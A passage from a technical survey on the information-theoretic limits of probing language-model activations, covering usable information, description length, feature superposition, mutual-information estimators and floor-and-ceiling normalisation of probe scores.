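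In a language model, noise that an experimenter adds independently to each recorded activation averages out. Noise added before an early layer may not, because the later layers process it together with the signal and spread the result over many coordinates. An ambiguous prompt can have the same effect without any added noise. If a 60-year-old writes like a typical 25-year-old, the coordinates that respond to signs of age can all shift in the wrong direction, and reading more of them would only make the decoder more confident in the wrong answer.

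## What changes when the probe is restricted, for example to a linear map?

If different prompts always produce different activations at every layer, differences in mutual information cannot explain why linear probes usually score much better on a deep layer than on the raw input.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, argues that experimenters should use the best probe they can train, however complex. A probe outputs a probability q(z|y) for each value of Z. Its log loss, the average of log 1/q(z|y), equals H(Z|Y) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between q and the true probabilities. H(Z) minus the log loss is therefore at most I(Z;Y), and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in a representation or has just learned the task. Pimentel and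 colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much more information BERT's vector for a word contains about a linguistic property than the word itself does. The vector determines the word, so the difference is I(Z;Y|W), where Z is the property, Y is the vector and W is the word, and it cannot be negative. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT exceeded the estimate for the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did so in every language, but by at most 12%. An estimated difference can be negative even though the true one can't, because the probe on BERT may miss more of the available information than the probe on words. So even with powerful probes, the results depend partly on how easy the information is to extract, and they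 say this ease of extraction needs a formal definition.

### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the decoder's limits into the definition of information. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, each of which turns a view into probabilities for the values of Z. The uncertainty left for this family is the lowest log loss that any member can reach:

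H_V(Z|Y) = min over f in V of the average of log 1/f(z|y)

H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no view. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Y→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|Y)

The family V must include predictors that ignore the view, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it equals R² times the variance of Z, up to a constant factor.

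A message and its RSA-encrypted form have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because anyone with unlimited computing power can recover the message from the encrypted form. But a family of ordinary language-processing models can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting it raises the usable information from about zero to whatever those models can extract from plain text. Xu and colleagues conclude that the data-processing inequality fails for usable information. They regard this as an advantage, because learning useful features consists of processing that increases usable information.

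Two neurons are enough to produce the same effect. Suppose each is on or off with equal probability, independently of the other, and Z is 1 when exactly one is on. The pair determines Z, so it carries 1 bit of information about Z. A logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability, can do no better than give Z = 1 a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If a third neuron switches on only when the first two are both on, a logistic probe can recover Z perfectly, since Z equals the sum of the first two activations minus twice the third. The third neuron therefore adds 1 bit of usable information, but it adds no mutual information because the first two neurons already determine its state.

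The colour of an Othello disc has the same structure if the network stores whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black if Black is about to move and the disc is that player's own, or if White is about to move and the disc is the opponent's. This fits the finding that linear probes failed on "black" and "white" but worked on "mine" and "yours".

Usable information cannot simply replace mutual information in the earlier limits. In the two-neuron example, a logistic probe leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, for which Fano's inequality would give an error of 50%. But the linear rule "answer 1 unless both neurons are off" is right in three cases out of four. Some logistic probes make these guesses, but none assigns each guess the appropriate 75% confidence.

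Fano's inequality does hold for families without this gap. Take a decoder with error ε, and a predictor that gives the decoder's guess probability 1 − ε and divides the rest equally among the other values. Its log loss is exactly h(ε) + ε log (M − 1). If the family contains such a predictor for each of its decoders, then

H_V(Z|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log (M − 1)

and the leftover uncertainty limits the accuracy of every decoder in the family. An experimenter who wants to turn a linear probe's log loss into a limit on linear accuracy has to check this condition first.

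A restricted probe can also find a view useful even if it does worse on that view than on a simpler one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a view adds beyond another variable W:

I_V(Y→Z|W) = H_V(Z|W) − H_V(Z|W,Y)

Suppose a linear probe leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when it sees only the word, 0.6 bits when it sees only the activations, and 0.3 bits when it sees both. Comparing the first two probes suggests that the activations provide 0.1 bits less information than the word. Conditional probing compares the first and third, and shows that the activations add 0.2 bits to what the word provides. With unrestricted probes the two comparisons agree, because the activations determine the word, but a linear probe may be unable to recover the word from the activations.

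Like mutual information, usable information is an average over a population. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines a version for single cases, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the true value with and without the input. It is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input.

### The cost of finding the decoder

Choosing a family V allows every decoder in V without penalty and excludes all others. A different objection to the data-processing argument is that it treats every decoder as already known, whereas an experimenter must learn the relationship between activations and labels from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concede in a footnote that the functions in their proof might be arbitrarily hard to estimate in practice.

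Description length measures how hard this learning is. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations for 10,000 texts, but only the sender has the yes-or-no labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit to convey the labels. If a threshold on one known activation separates the labels, the sender only has to specify where the threshold falls among the sorted values (10,001 options) and which side means "yes" (two options). That takes about 14 bits for all 10,000 labels. If the activations are encrypted and the receiver cannot find any pattern in them, each label takes a full bit, for a total of 10,000. If the labels are balanced, the mutual information per label is 1 bit in both cases. Voita and Titov applied this idea to probing, as Choi and colleagues note.

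The sender and receiver can also train a probe as they go, predicting each new label from the earlier ones. The description length is then the sum of the log losses on all the predictions, including the poor early ones. Two layers can therefore have different description lengths even when fully trained probes are equally accurate on both, if a probe needs more examples to learn from one layer than from the other.

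A Bayesian observer does the same thing with explicit beliefs. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate decoder and updates these probabilities after each label. If the correct decoder had a prior probability of 2^(−L), the observer's total log loss exceeds that decoder's own loss by at most L bits, however many labels follow. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) belongs to this line of work.

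Which side of the dispute is right depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, the fixed L bits are negligible per label, and all layers with the same mutual information score equally, as Pimentel and colleagues argue. With 10,000 labels, a decoder that takes 5,000 bits to identify is much less useful than one that takes 14. But these bit counts depend on the prior, and an observer who already considers the decryption rule likely would need few bits to identify it. A ranking of layers by description length therefore depends on which decoders the experimenter counts as simple, and a ranking based on a choice of V has the same problem.

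### Why middle layers can score best

Choi and colleagues keep the ordinary definition of mutual information and treat a probe as an imperfect way to estimate it. They use a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which writes mutual information as a maximum over all functions T that assign a score to a label and a view:

I(Z;Y) = max over T of [average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over independent pairs)]

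Independent pairs again match each view with a label drawn separately, and the result is in nats. Any function T gives a value no higher than the true information, so this is called a variational lower bound. A linear probe corresponds to a T that is linear in the activations, and training the probe raises the bound. A larger probe searches more functions and can get closer to the true value. Fine-tuning can also get closer, because it retrains the network's later layers and in effect makes them part of the probe.

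On this account, a linear probe's score can peak in the middle of the network if the information first becomes easier to extract linearly but later losses of information outweigh that gain.

Choi and colleagues probed XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, for which of 76 words a short recording contained. A linear probe's estimate of the information about the word was highest in the middle layers. Fine-tuning gave a higher estimate at every layer, so the later layers still held information that the linear probe had missed. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, tried on five layers, gave estimates between the two. The middle-layer peak faded when they removed rarer words to make the task easier, and it did not appear when the probes identified phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. However, they averaged each layer's activations over time before probing. The average at one layer does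 not determine the average at the next, so the data-processing inequality does not guarantee that the information in these averages falls with depth.

They also propose the margin, the gap between two classes in the probe's output, as a measure of how good a representation is. They prove that if a linear probe separates two equally common classes with margin γ, its estimate of the information is within e^(−γ) nats of the true value. This is because a suitable probe gives the right answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), so its log loss is at most ln(1 + e^(−γ)). With a margin of 3, the estimate misses less than 0.05 of the 0.69 nats. But doubling the probe's weights doubles the margin without changing the representation, so margins can be compared across layers only if the experimenter limits the size of the weights.

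For a standard linear probe, this estimate and Xu and colleagues' usable information both equal the entropy of the label minus the lowest log loss a linear probe can reach. A low value may underestimate the mutual information, but it correctly describes what linear readers can extract, which matters if the next layer of the network is itself such a reader.

### More features than dimensions

Linear readout has another limitation when a network stores many features in the same activations. A feature here is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as whether the text is in French. In a common model, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than dimensions, which researchers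 call superposition, some directions must overlap, and a linear readout of one feature picks up interference from others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an example with two features in one dimension. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and let the activation be the first feature minus the second. The best linear estimate of the first feature explains only half its variance, because the second feature contributes equal variance to the activation. A ReLU decoder, which replaces negative numbers with 0, explains 99% of the variance because it is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

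The example also shows that a linear probe's performance depends on how it is scored. The probe cannot recover the first feature's value well on average, but it can classify almost perfectly whether the feature is active by thresholding the activation at ½. It then makes the same rare errors as the ReLU decoder.

For larger numbers of features, the average interference has a floor. Suppose a linear readout for each of m features responds to its own feature with strength 1. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that its mean squared response to the other features is at least

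(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

The proof arranges the responses in an m × m matrix, which has rank at most d because every response passes through d activations. Since the diagonal entries sum to m, this limit on the rank means that the squares of all the entries must sum to at least m²/d. The squared diagonal entries contribute only m to that sum, and the rest comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are interference.

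With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the floor is 0.0017, which corresponds to a typical response of 0.041 to each unrelated feature. Several features are usually active at once, so these responses can add up. If 13 unrelated features each have the value 1 and all push a readout in the same direction, they add 0.54 to it, which is enough to cross a threshold of ½ even when the readout's own feature is absent.

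Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that order k² log m dimensions are enough to keep a linear probe's error below t for every combination of k active features out of m. They give each feature a random direction with unit length and read it along that same direction. With enough dimensions, every pair of directions overlaps by less than t/k, so k active features together contribute less than t to the reading of any other feature.

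They also prove that any linear readout needs at least order

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

dimensions, provided the allowed error is not too small. This holds even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. The proof applies a theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that a table of low rank with large diagonal entries must also have a large entry somewhere else. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than t/k. Counting these pairs shows that some readout must receive interference of this size from at least 2k other features. At least k of them push in the same direction, and activating those k produces an error greater than t. The result also covers readouts that only classify a feature as present or absent, and adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU does not significantly increase the number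 of features.

A linear decoder needs more dimensions than a nonlinear one, for which order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Basis pursuit, a classical nonlinear method, considers all the combinations of features that could have produced the activations and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination of k features exactly. The activations therefore leave no uncertainty about the features, so Fano's inequality sets no limit on recovering them.

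Garg and colleagues also found that a feature's direction and the best direction for reading it can be almost perpendicular. The readout direction must have little overlap with the directions of other features, but it doesn't have to line up closely with the direction of the feature it reads. The weights of a successful linear probe therefore may not show the direction in which the network writes the feature, although the two directions must be close if both vectors have lengths near 1.

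### When the worst case is rare

A guarantee for every combination has to cover cases in which all the interference points the same way. If the directions are random, interference from different features usually partly cancels, so the sum of k contributions grows roughly with the square root of k instead of with k. In the example with 512 dimensions, 13 active features typically produce interference of about 0.15, compared with 0.54 in the worst case.

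Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this cancellation to replace k² with k. For a given set of k active features, randomly chosen directions and no other noise, a linear readout of all m features has an error below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2m/δ)

For a million features and an allowed error of ½, which is enough to tell 0 from 1, the results compare as follows.

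| Active features, k | Dimensions sufficient for every combination | Dimensions sufficient for one given combination, with 99% probability | k ln(m/k), the order for nonlinear recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 760 | 61 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 | 115 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 | 216 |
| 100 | 2,200,000 | 15,000 | 921 |

The first two columns of dimensions come from explicit formulas, which may overestimate the true minimum. The last column leaves out a constant factor, so only its growth can be compared with the others. With 100 active features, the worst-case construction needs more dimensions than there are features, so using a separate neuron for each feature would take fewer dimensions.

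Other models show the same gap between typical and worst cases. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear readout followed by a bias and a ReLU. With suitable directions and randomly chosen active features, this readout identifies the whole active set with high probability when up to about d/log m features are active. It can succeed for every possible set only when fewer than about √d features are active, even with specially arranged directions. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder task of determining, for every pair of features, whether both are active. When k is very small compared with m, this requires between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, depending on the threshold and on whether the criterion is a high probability of no errors or an expected number of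 errors that goes to zero.

All these typical-case results assume random directions or random active features. Vompa fixes the active set before drawing the directions, so the 99% figure applies to each combination of active features separately and does not rule out failures on some combinations. In a trained network, the directions are fixed and related features tend to occur together. If the features that interfere with a readout often appear in the same texts, errors could be much more common than the random model predicts. Vompa's simulations also used random directions, so they support the formula but do not show how well it describes a language model.

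Borobia and colleagues analysed 40 publicly released sets of directions from trained models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, and calculated how far the best linear readout's interference was above the floor. The excess was 0.55% to 20%, while random directions of matching size were within 0.05% of the floor. When they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess was only 0.4% to 0.65%, which suggests that most of the excess in trained models comes from what the model learned.

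The excess measures how unevenly the directions share the space. Some features overlap with others more than average and are harder to read, while others are easier. In all 40 sets, at least one feature became impossible to recover reliably with a linear rule at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the matching random set. This again concerns the worst combination for the worst feature. The average over all features can therefore be close to ideal while a linear probe for one feature faces a much tighter limit.

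### A probe that learns the labels

A larger probe is less likely to miss information but more likely to store the training labels in its weights. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit any yes-or-no labels for 4,097 inputs, unless their activations happen to satisfy a special linear relation. Perfect training accuracy on a dataset of that size is therefore no evidence about the network.

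Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, limit how much memorisation alone can achieve. They assume N random yes-or-no labels, equally likely to be either answer, and activations that carry no information about them. If the probe's trained weights can store at most P bits, its expected training accuracy is at most

½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

The proof applies Fano's inequality with the probe's weights in place of the view. The probe's guesses can contain information about the labels only through its weights, so at least N − P of the N bits of uncertainty about the labels remain. That is an average of at least 1 − P/N bits per label, which limits how many guesses can be right. A standard entropy inequality then gives the simpler formula above.

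If the activations carry no information about the labels, a probe that can store 1,000 bits and trains on 10,000 labels can reach an expected training accuracy of at most 0.69. With 100,000 labels, the limit falls to 0.56. Higher accuracy would require more storage.

P is difficult to choose. An ordinary linear probe with 4,096 weights takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per weight, so for 10,000 labels the formula gives a limit above 100%. The bound is useful only if the probe's effective capacity is far smaller than its storage size, and Zhang and colleagues assume this capacity in their derivation and do not calculate it for their own probe.

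They also ran the probe on an untrained, randomly initialised network, where it did little better than guessing on most tasks. For example, on true-or-false questions about a hard set of logical deductions, it scored 52% on the random network and 92% on the pre-trained one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high scores come from knowledge in the trained network. But on the multiple-choice version, which had four equally common answers and so a guessing score of 25%, the probe scored between 35% and 57% on the random network, depending on difficulty.

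The scores were on new questions, so memorised labels cannot explain them. The labels were not random either, because the text of each question determines its answer. A random network can preserve much of that text in its activations, and the probe can learn part of the task from it. This counts as recovering the hidden variable in terms of mutual information, but it is not evidence that the network learned to compute the answer during training.

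## Can the limits be computed from data?

The worked examples gave all the probabilities, so finding H(Z|Y) took only arithmetic. An experimenter with a real network has only a sample of texts, with their labels and activations. The usual way to estimate H(Z|Y) is to train a probe and measure its average log loss, L, on held-out texts. Apart from sampling error, H(Z) − L is a lower bound on I(Z;Y), which Pimentel and colleagues use to argue for powerful probes.

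Showing that every decoder makes errors with Fano's inequality requires an upper bound on the information. A probe's high log loss does not provide one, because the probe may have missed information that another decoder would find. In the earlier example with two neurons, a logistic probe's log loss suggested a minimum error of 50%, although the neurons determine Z.

Larger neural estimators of mutual information have the same problem. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two popular ones give lower bounds, so a low estimate does not show that the mutual information is low.

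Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used the bound to ask whether a robot's cameras reveal that a pan of wax is overheating. A linear probe on encoded infrared images accounted for 80% of the label's entropy, and a probe on encoded colour images for 22%. They say the colour camera has an "estimation gap", meaning that its images do not reveal whether the wax is too hot. The infrared result is good evidence that those images contain the information, but the colour result shows only that a linear probe found little of it in one encoder's output. In a separate test, a controller trained on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one trained on both kinds of image always succeeded. This makes the gap more plausible, but it is also a result about particular trained systems.

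### Information that a probe's accuracy certifies

Fano's inequality does work with a trained probe if the experimenter turns it round. It holds for every decoder, so a probe with error ε shows that

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Z) − h(ε) − ε log (M − 1)

If a probe classifies 16 equally common topics with 71% accuracy, the view must carry at least 2 of the 4 bits needed to identify the topic. That accuracy would be impossible if noise or rounding had left only 1 bit.

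The experimenter must score the probe on new texts, since a large probe can memorise random labels, and its accuracy on the training texts would appear to certify all 4 bits. The calculation also needs the true H(Z). Suppose one topic accounts for 71% of texts and the other 15 are equally rare. A probe that always predicts the most common topic is right 71% of the time, but H(Z) is only 2 bits, so the certified information is zero.

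Sampling error lowers the certified amount further. If a probe gets 710 of 1,000 independent texts right, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least about 68.5%, which certifies 1.9 bits. Getting 71 out of 100 right certifies about 1.6 bits. Texts by the same writer, or video frames from the same recording, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Kim and colleagues kept four of their 40 recordings of the wax for evaluation.

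Log loss can certify more information than accuracy can. The three earlier views of 16 topics each carry 2 bits, and the log loss of a probe that outputs the correct probabilities certifies the full 2 bits for each view.

| View | Best accuracy | Bits certified by accuracy | Bits certified by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 71% | 2.0 | 2 |
| Intermittent | 53% | 1.2 | 2 |
| Coarse | 25% | 0.3 | 2 |

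But log loss heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a probe is right 71% of the time on 16 balanced classes, but always gives its guess a probability of 99.9% and spreads the rest evenly. Its log loss is about 4 bits, so it certifies no information about Z. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting the probe's confidence on separate calibration data. Choi and colleagues derive limits on the estimate H(Z) − L for a given accuracy. If a probe has the same 71% accuracy on these classes and never gives the true class a probability below 0.1%, their formula only narrows the estimate to between −1.7 and 3.7 bits.

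### Why samples alone cannot rule out recovery

Without assumptions about the data, no method can show that a label is unrecoverable, even with better probes. Suppose 10,000 texts produce 10,000 different activation vectors, and every probe predicts the label no better than chance. The activations may carry no information about the label, or each vector may determine its label through an enormous table with no pattern in it. Because no vector occurs twice, the sample is equally likely under both explanations.

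Assuming that similar activations have similar labels would exclude the patternless table. But the experimenter would have to justify this assumption, which might not hold because a deterministic network can encode information in very small differences between activations.

The difficulty goes away if the view is so coarse that each reading occurs many times. Eight on-off neurons have 256 possible readings. A decoder assigns one of 16 topics to each reading, so the number of possible decoders is finite, at 16^256. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Applied to all these decoders at once, with a million independent texts, it gives 95% confidence that no decoder's true accuracy exceeds its accuracy on the sample by more than 1.9 percentage points. The best decoder on the sample picks the most common topic for each reading. If it scores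 40%, then with the same confidence, no decoder can exceed 41.9% on the population.

With 10,000 texts, the margin grows to 19 points. With 20 neurons and a million texts, it exceeds 100 points, so the method gives no limit. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) takes a similar approach to mutual information. It bounds how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities, then how much the mutual information can change over that distance. The resulting intervals hold for any distribution and sample size, provided both variables have finitely many values.

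### What can supply an upper bound

For finer views, the experimenter has to know something beyond the sample.

| Source of the upper bound | What it limits | What the experimenter must know |
|---|---|---|
| A count of stored bits | The view's information about anything | That the decoder receives nothing except those bits |
| A known noise density | The view's information about the activations, and so about Z | The exact noise, and a limit on the variance or range of the activations |
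| A complete model of how the data arise | H(Z\|Y) and the Bayes error, both exactly | That the data really follow the model |

A complete model exists for artificial data, such as the simulated studies on which Garg trained small networks, but not for ordinary text, so researchers have to estimate the limit for text.

The other two sources are available for any network but usually give limits that are far too high. If a view adds independent Gaussian noise to n activations, and each activation has S times the variance of the noise, then

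I(Z;Y) ≤ I(A;Y) ≤ (n/2) log (1 + S)

This maximum is the capacity of the noisy view. For 4,096 activations and S = 1, it is 2,048 bits, while identifying a topic with 16 possible values takes only 4 bits. Reducing the capacity to 2 bits would require noise with a standard deviation 38 times that of the activations.

Correlations between the activations can lower the limit. If the same total variance is split equally among only ten directions, the capacity falls from 2,048 bits to 43, which is still ten times the number needed to identify the topic.

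Capacity is so loose because it includes information about everything in the text. Suppose a yes-or-no concept shifts one activation up or down by one standard deviation of the noise, and the other 4,095 activations are unrelated to it. The Bayes error is 16%, as in the earlier example with a single activation, but the capacity could still be 2,048 bits. To find the lower limit, the experimenter would need the distribution of the activations for each value of the concept, and learning that from samples brings back the original problem.

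### Upper bounds that use a learned model

Several estimators do give upper bounds on mutual information when the noise density is known. One, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, credit to Alemi and colleagues, is

I(A;Y) ≤ average of log [p(y|a) / r(y)]

Here p(y|a) is the density of a reading given the activations, and r is any density the experimenter chooses. The bound exceeds the true value by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of readings and r, which cannot be negative. Cheng and colleagues propose another bound, CLUB, which needs no r. It is the average of log p(y|a) over real pairs minus its average over independent pairs.

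When a Gaussian activation and its noise both have variance 1, the noisy reading carries 0.5 bits of information about the activation. The first bound gives 0.5 bits if r matches the distribution of the readings, and 0.72 bits if r is a standard Gaussian, which Alemi and colleagues used. CLUB gives 1.44 bits. All three values are valid upper bounds, but like the capacity formula, they limit information about the activation as a whole.

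To bound the information about a hidden variable, the experimenter would need p(y|z) or p(z|y), which nobody knows for a real network. Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate the missing density, and acknowledge that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If this second network gives the same prediction for every input, the two averages in their formula cancel and the supposed upper bound is zero, however much information the view contains.

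The learned version is provably still an upper bound if the learned joint distribution is at least as close to the real pairs as to the independent pairs, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the learned density is within a small divergence δ of the true one, the estimate provably falls below the true value by less than δ, if at all. Checking either condition requires knowing how far the learned distribution is from the true one. The learned version is therefore useful for training a network to hide information, but it can't be used to prove that the information is gone.

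### How much information samples can certify

Lower bounds run into a limit when the information is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and, for every possible distribution, returns a value below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. They prove that for N of 50 or more, the method returns at most

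2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. A million samples can thus certify at most about 47 bits. Certifying 2,048 bits would take a number of samples with more than 300 digits.

The proof uses the same fact as the birthday paradox. Suppose all N samples are different. They might come from a distribution with an enormous number of values, or from one with only a large multiple of N² equally likely values, where repeats are still unlikely. The entropy of the second distribution is about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. Since the method cannot tell the two cases apart, it must return a value low enough for the second.

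This limit rarely matters for a single concept. For example, information about a topic with 16 values is at most 4 bits, and an ordinary test set is enough to certify most of that. The limit affects methods that try to measure all the information a layer carries about its input.

One such method is MINE, which trains a neural network to maximise the Donsker-Varadhan formula that Choi and colleagues applied to probes. Belghazi and colleagues introduced it and claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. The formula averages e^T over independent pairs, and extremely rare pairs can dominate that average. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in N samples, so a cautious estimate must allow for it and cannot exceed ln N. The sample size must therefore grow exponentially with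 the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes.

Estimation remains difficult even without the guarantee. Poole, Ozair and colleagues found in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that the available lower bounds had either high bias or high variance when the information was large. Song and Ermon proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) that the variance of MINE can grow exponentially with the true information under some conditions. In their experiments, some estimators also violated the data-processing inequality. An estimate of the information in one layer therefore does not reliably limit the information in the next, although the true value does.

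### How current estimators perform

Recent benchmarks show that estimates of mutual information can be accurate when the dependence between two variables is simple. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-number vectors that shared 4 bits of information. Neural estimators came close to 4 bits with as few as 256 samples when the dependence involved only ten underlying variables, but about 100,000 samples were not enough when it was spread over 500.

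The standard estimators failed when the true information was 8 bits. InfoNCE trains a network to pick out an item's true partner from a batch of candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so with batches of 128 it levelled off near 7 bits. SMILE, a version of MINE that clips extreme values, greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew, so it was not a dependable lower bound. A version of SMILE that penalises overly detailed internal representations stayed close to 8 bits.

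Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, extrapolating to an unlimited sample, and reporting failure if the trend is not roughly linear. They tried this on pairs of distorted images of handwritten digits that shared only the digit. Assuming each image determines its digit, the true information was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. From 16,384 pairs, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

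That estimate is good, but it would lead to a false impossibility claim. If an experimenter took 3.13 bits as the most an image reveals about its digit, 0.19 bits of uncertainty would remain. Fano's inequality would then imply that every classifier errs at least 1.8% of the time, although the true minimum in this setup is zero.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate densities from the distances between samples, needed little computation and did best in low dimensions. Methods based on diffusion models did better with many dimensions and large amounts of information, but needed more samples. The family that includes MINE and InfoNCE worked best on compressed data.

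Estimates could also change when the mutual information did not. In one test, a diffusion-based estimator gave about 100 nats for 64-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information was 128 nats. After a one-to-one rescaling of each coordinate, which leaves mutual information unchanged, it gave about 50 nats.

Estimates on real images were much more accurate after compression. On raw images of handwritten digits paired by class, which share 2.3 nats of information, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and a related estimator by 1.36. On CIFAR-10 photographs compressed to 16 numbers each, with the same shared information, both were within 0.02 nats of the true value. A nearest-neighbour method called KSG was just as accurate on these compressed images. Another, WKL, had an error equal to the true value at every level tested, as if it had always returned zero.

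An experimenter could similarly compress a layer before estimating its information about a concept. By the data-processing inequality, compression cannot add information, so even a perfect estimate for the compressed layer would be only a lower bound on the original layer's information.

All the estimators in this benchmark levelled off at high values, even on simple Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues attribute part of this to numerical precision. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share about 6.6 nats of information. Changing the correlation by one millionth, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, can make the shared information infinite.

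### Are Rényi measures easier to estimate?

At infinite order, it is easy to find a lower bound on the information. H_∞(Z|Y) depends only on the best achievable accuracy, so a probe that is right 71% of the time shows that H_∞(Z|Y) is at most 0.49 bits. This requires neither calibrated probabilities nor a formula for log loss. As at order 1, however, a poor probe gives only an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty.

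Maximal leakage avoids this problem when the noise and the range of the activations are known, because its upper bound can then be computed without samples. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also describes this independence from the data distribution as an advantage. However, the bound is very loose for a whole layer.

The order-2 entropy of a single variable, H₂(Y), can be estimated from relatively few readings because it depends only on Σ P(y)², the probability that two independent readings match. A sample of 10,000 readings contains about 50 million pairs, so if there are a million equally likely possible readings, about 50 pairs should match. That is enough for a rough estimate of H₂(Y), even though the sample misses 99% of the possible readings. But H₂(Y) is only a lower bound on H(Y), and limiting how much information the view can carry requires an upper bound.

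The order-2 version of Fano's inequality uses H₂(Z|Y), which depends on the probabilities of all the labels at each reading. With exact activations, each reading typically occurs only once, with one label, so the sample does not reveal those probabilities.

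## What was found when limits were set against real probes, explanations and monitors?

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg, an independent researcher, proposed a method for interpreting probe scores and checked it on two simulations for which he could calculate the limits exactly. He then applied it to measured data and to published probes of language models.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg compares each score with two reference points. Let W be a set of simple inputs that the experimenter declares in advance, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best R² that any decoder can reach from W alone, and the ceiling is the best R² from the full input X:

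floor = 1 − E Var(Z|W) / Var(Z)

ceiling = 1 − E Var(Z|X) / Var(Z)

The gap between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

normalised score = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an R² of 0.6 recovers half the headroom between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.7. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6, a probe with the same score has found everything the input reveals about Z. If the floor is 0.6, the score is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the simple inputs.

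By the data-processing inequality, no probe can exceed the ceiling as long as the activations depend only on X. The floor is a threshold for interpreting scores. A probe can fall below it, giving a negative normalised score, if the activations have lost some of the information in W.

Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose Z depends on W and on another quantity, θ, which the network has to infer from the rest of the input. If θ barely affects Z, then W already predicts Z well and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If the input reveals little about θ, the ceiling falls towards the floor, which he calls weak identification. He proves a bound for each case:

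headroom ≤ E[L(W)² Var(θ|W)] / Var(Z)

headroom ≤ r² I(X;θ|W) / (2 Var(Z)), with I in nats

When W is fixed, L(W) is the steepest rate at which Z changes with θ, and r is the widest range over which θ can move Z.

Both proofs start from the best estimate of Z. Headroom times Var(Z) equals the average squared change in that estimate when the decoder is given all of X instead of only W. For a given W, the variance of this change cannot exceed the variance of Z, which leads to the first bound. For the second bound, the change is at most r times the distance between the decoder's probability distributions for θ given W and given X. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average squared distance to half the mutual information.

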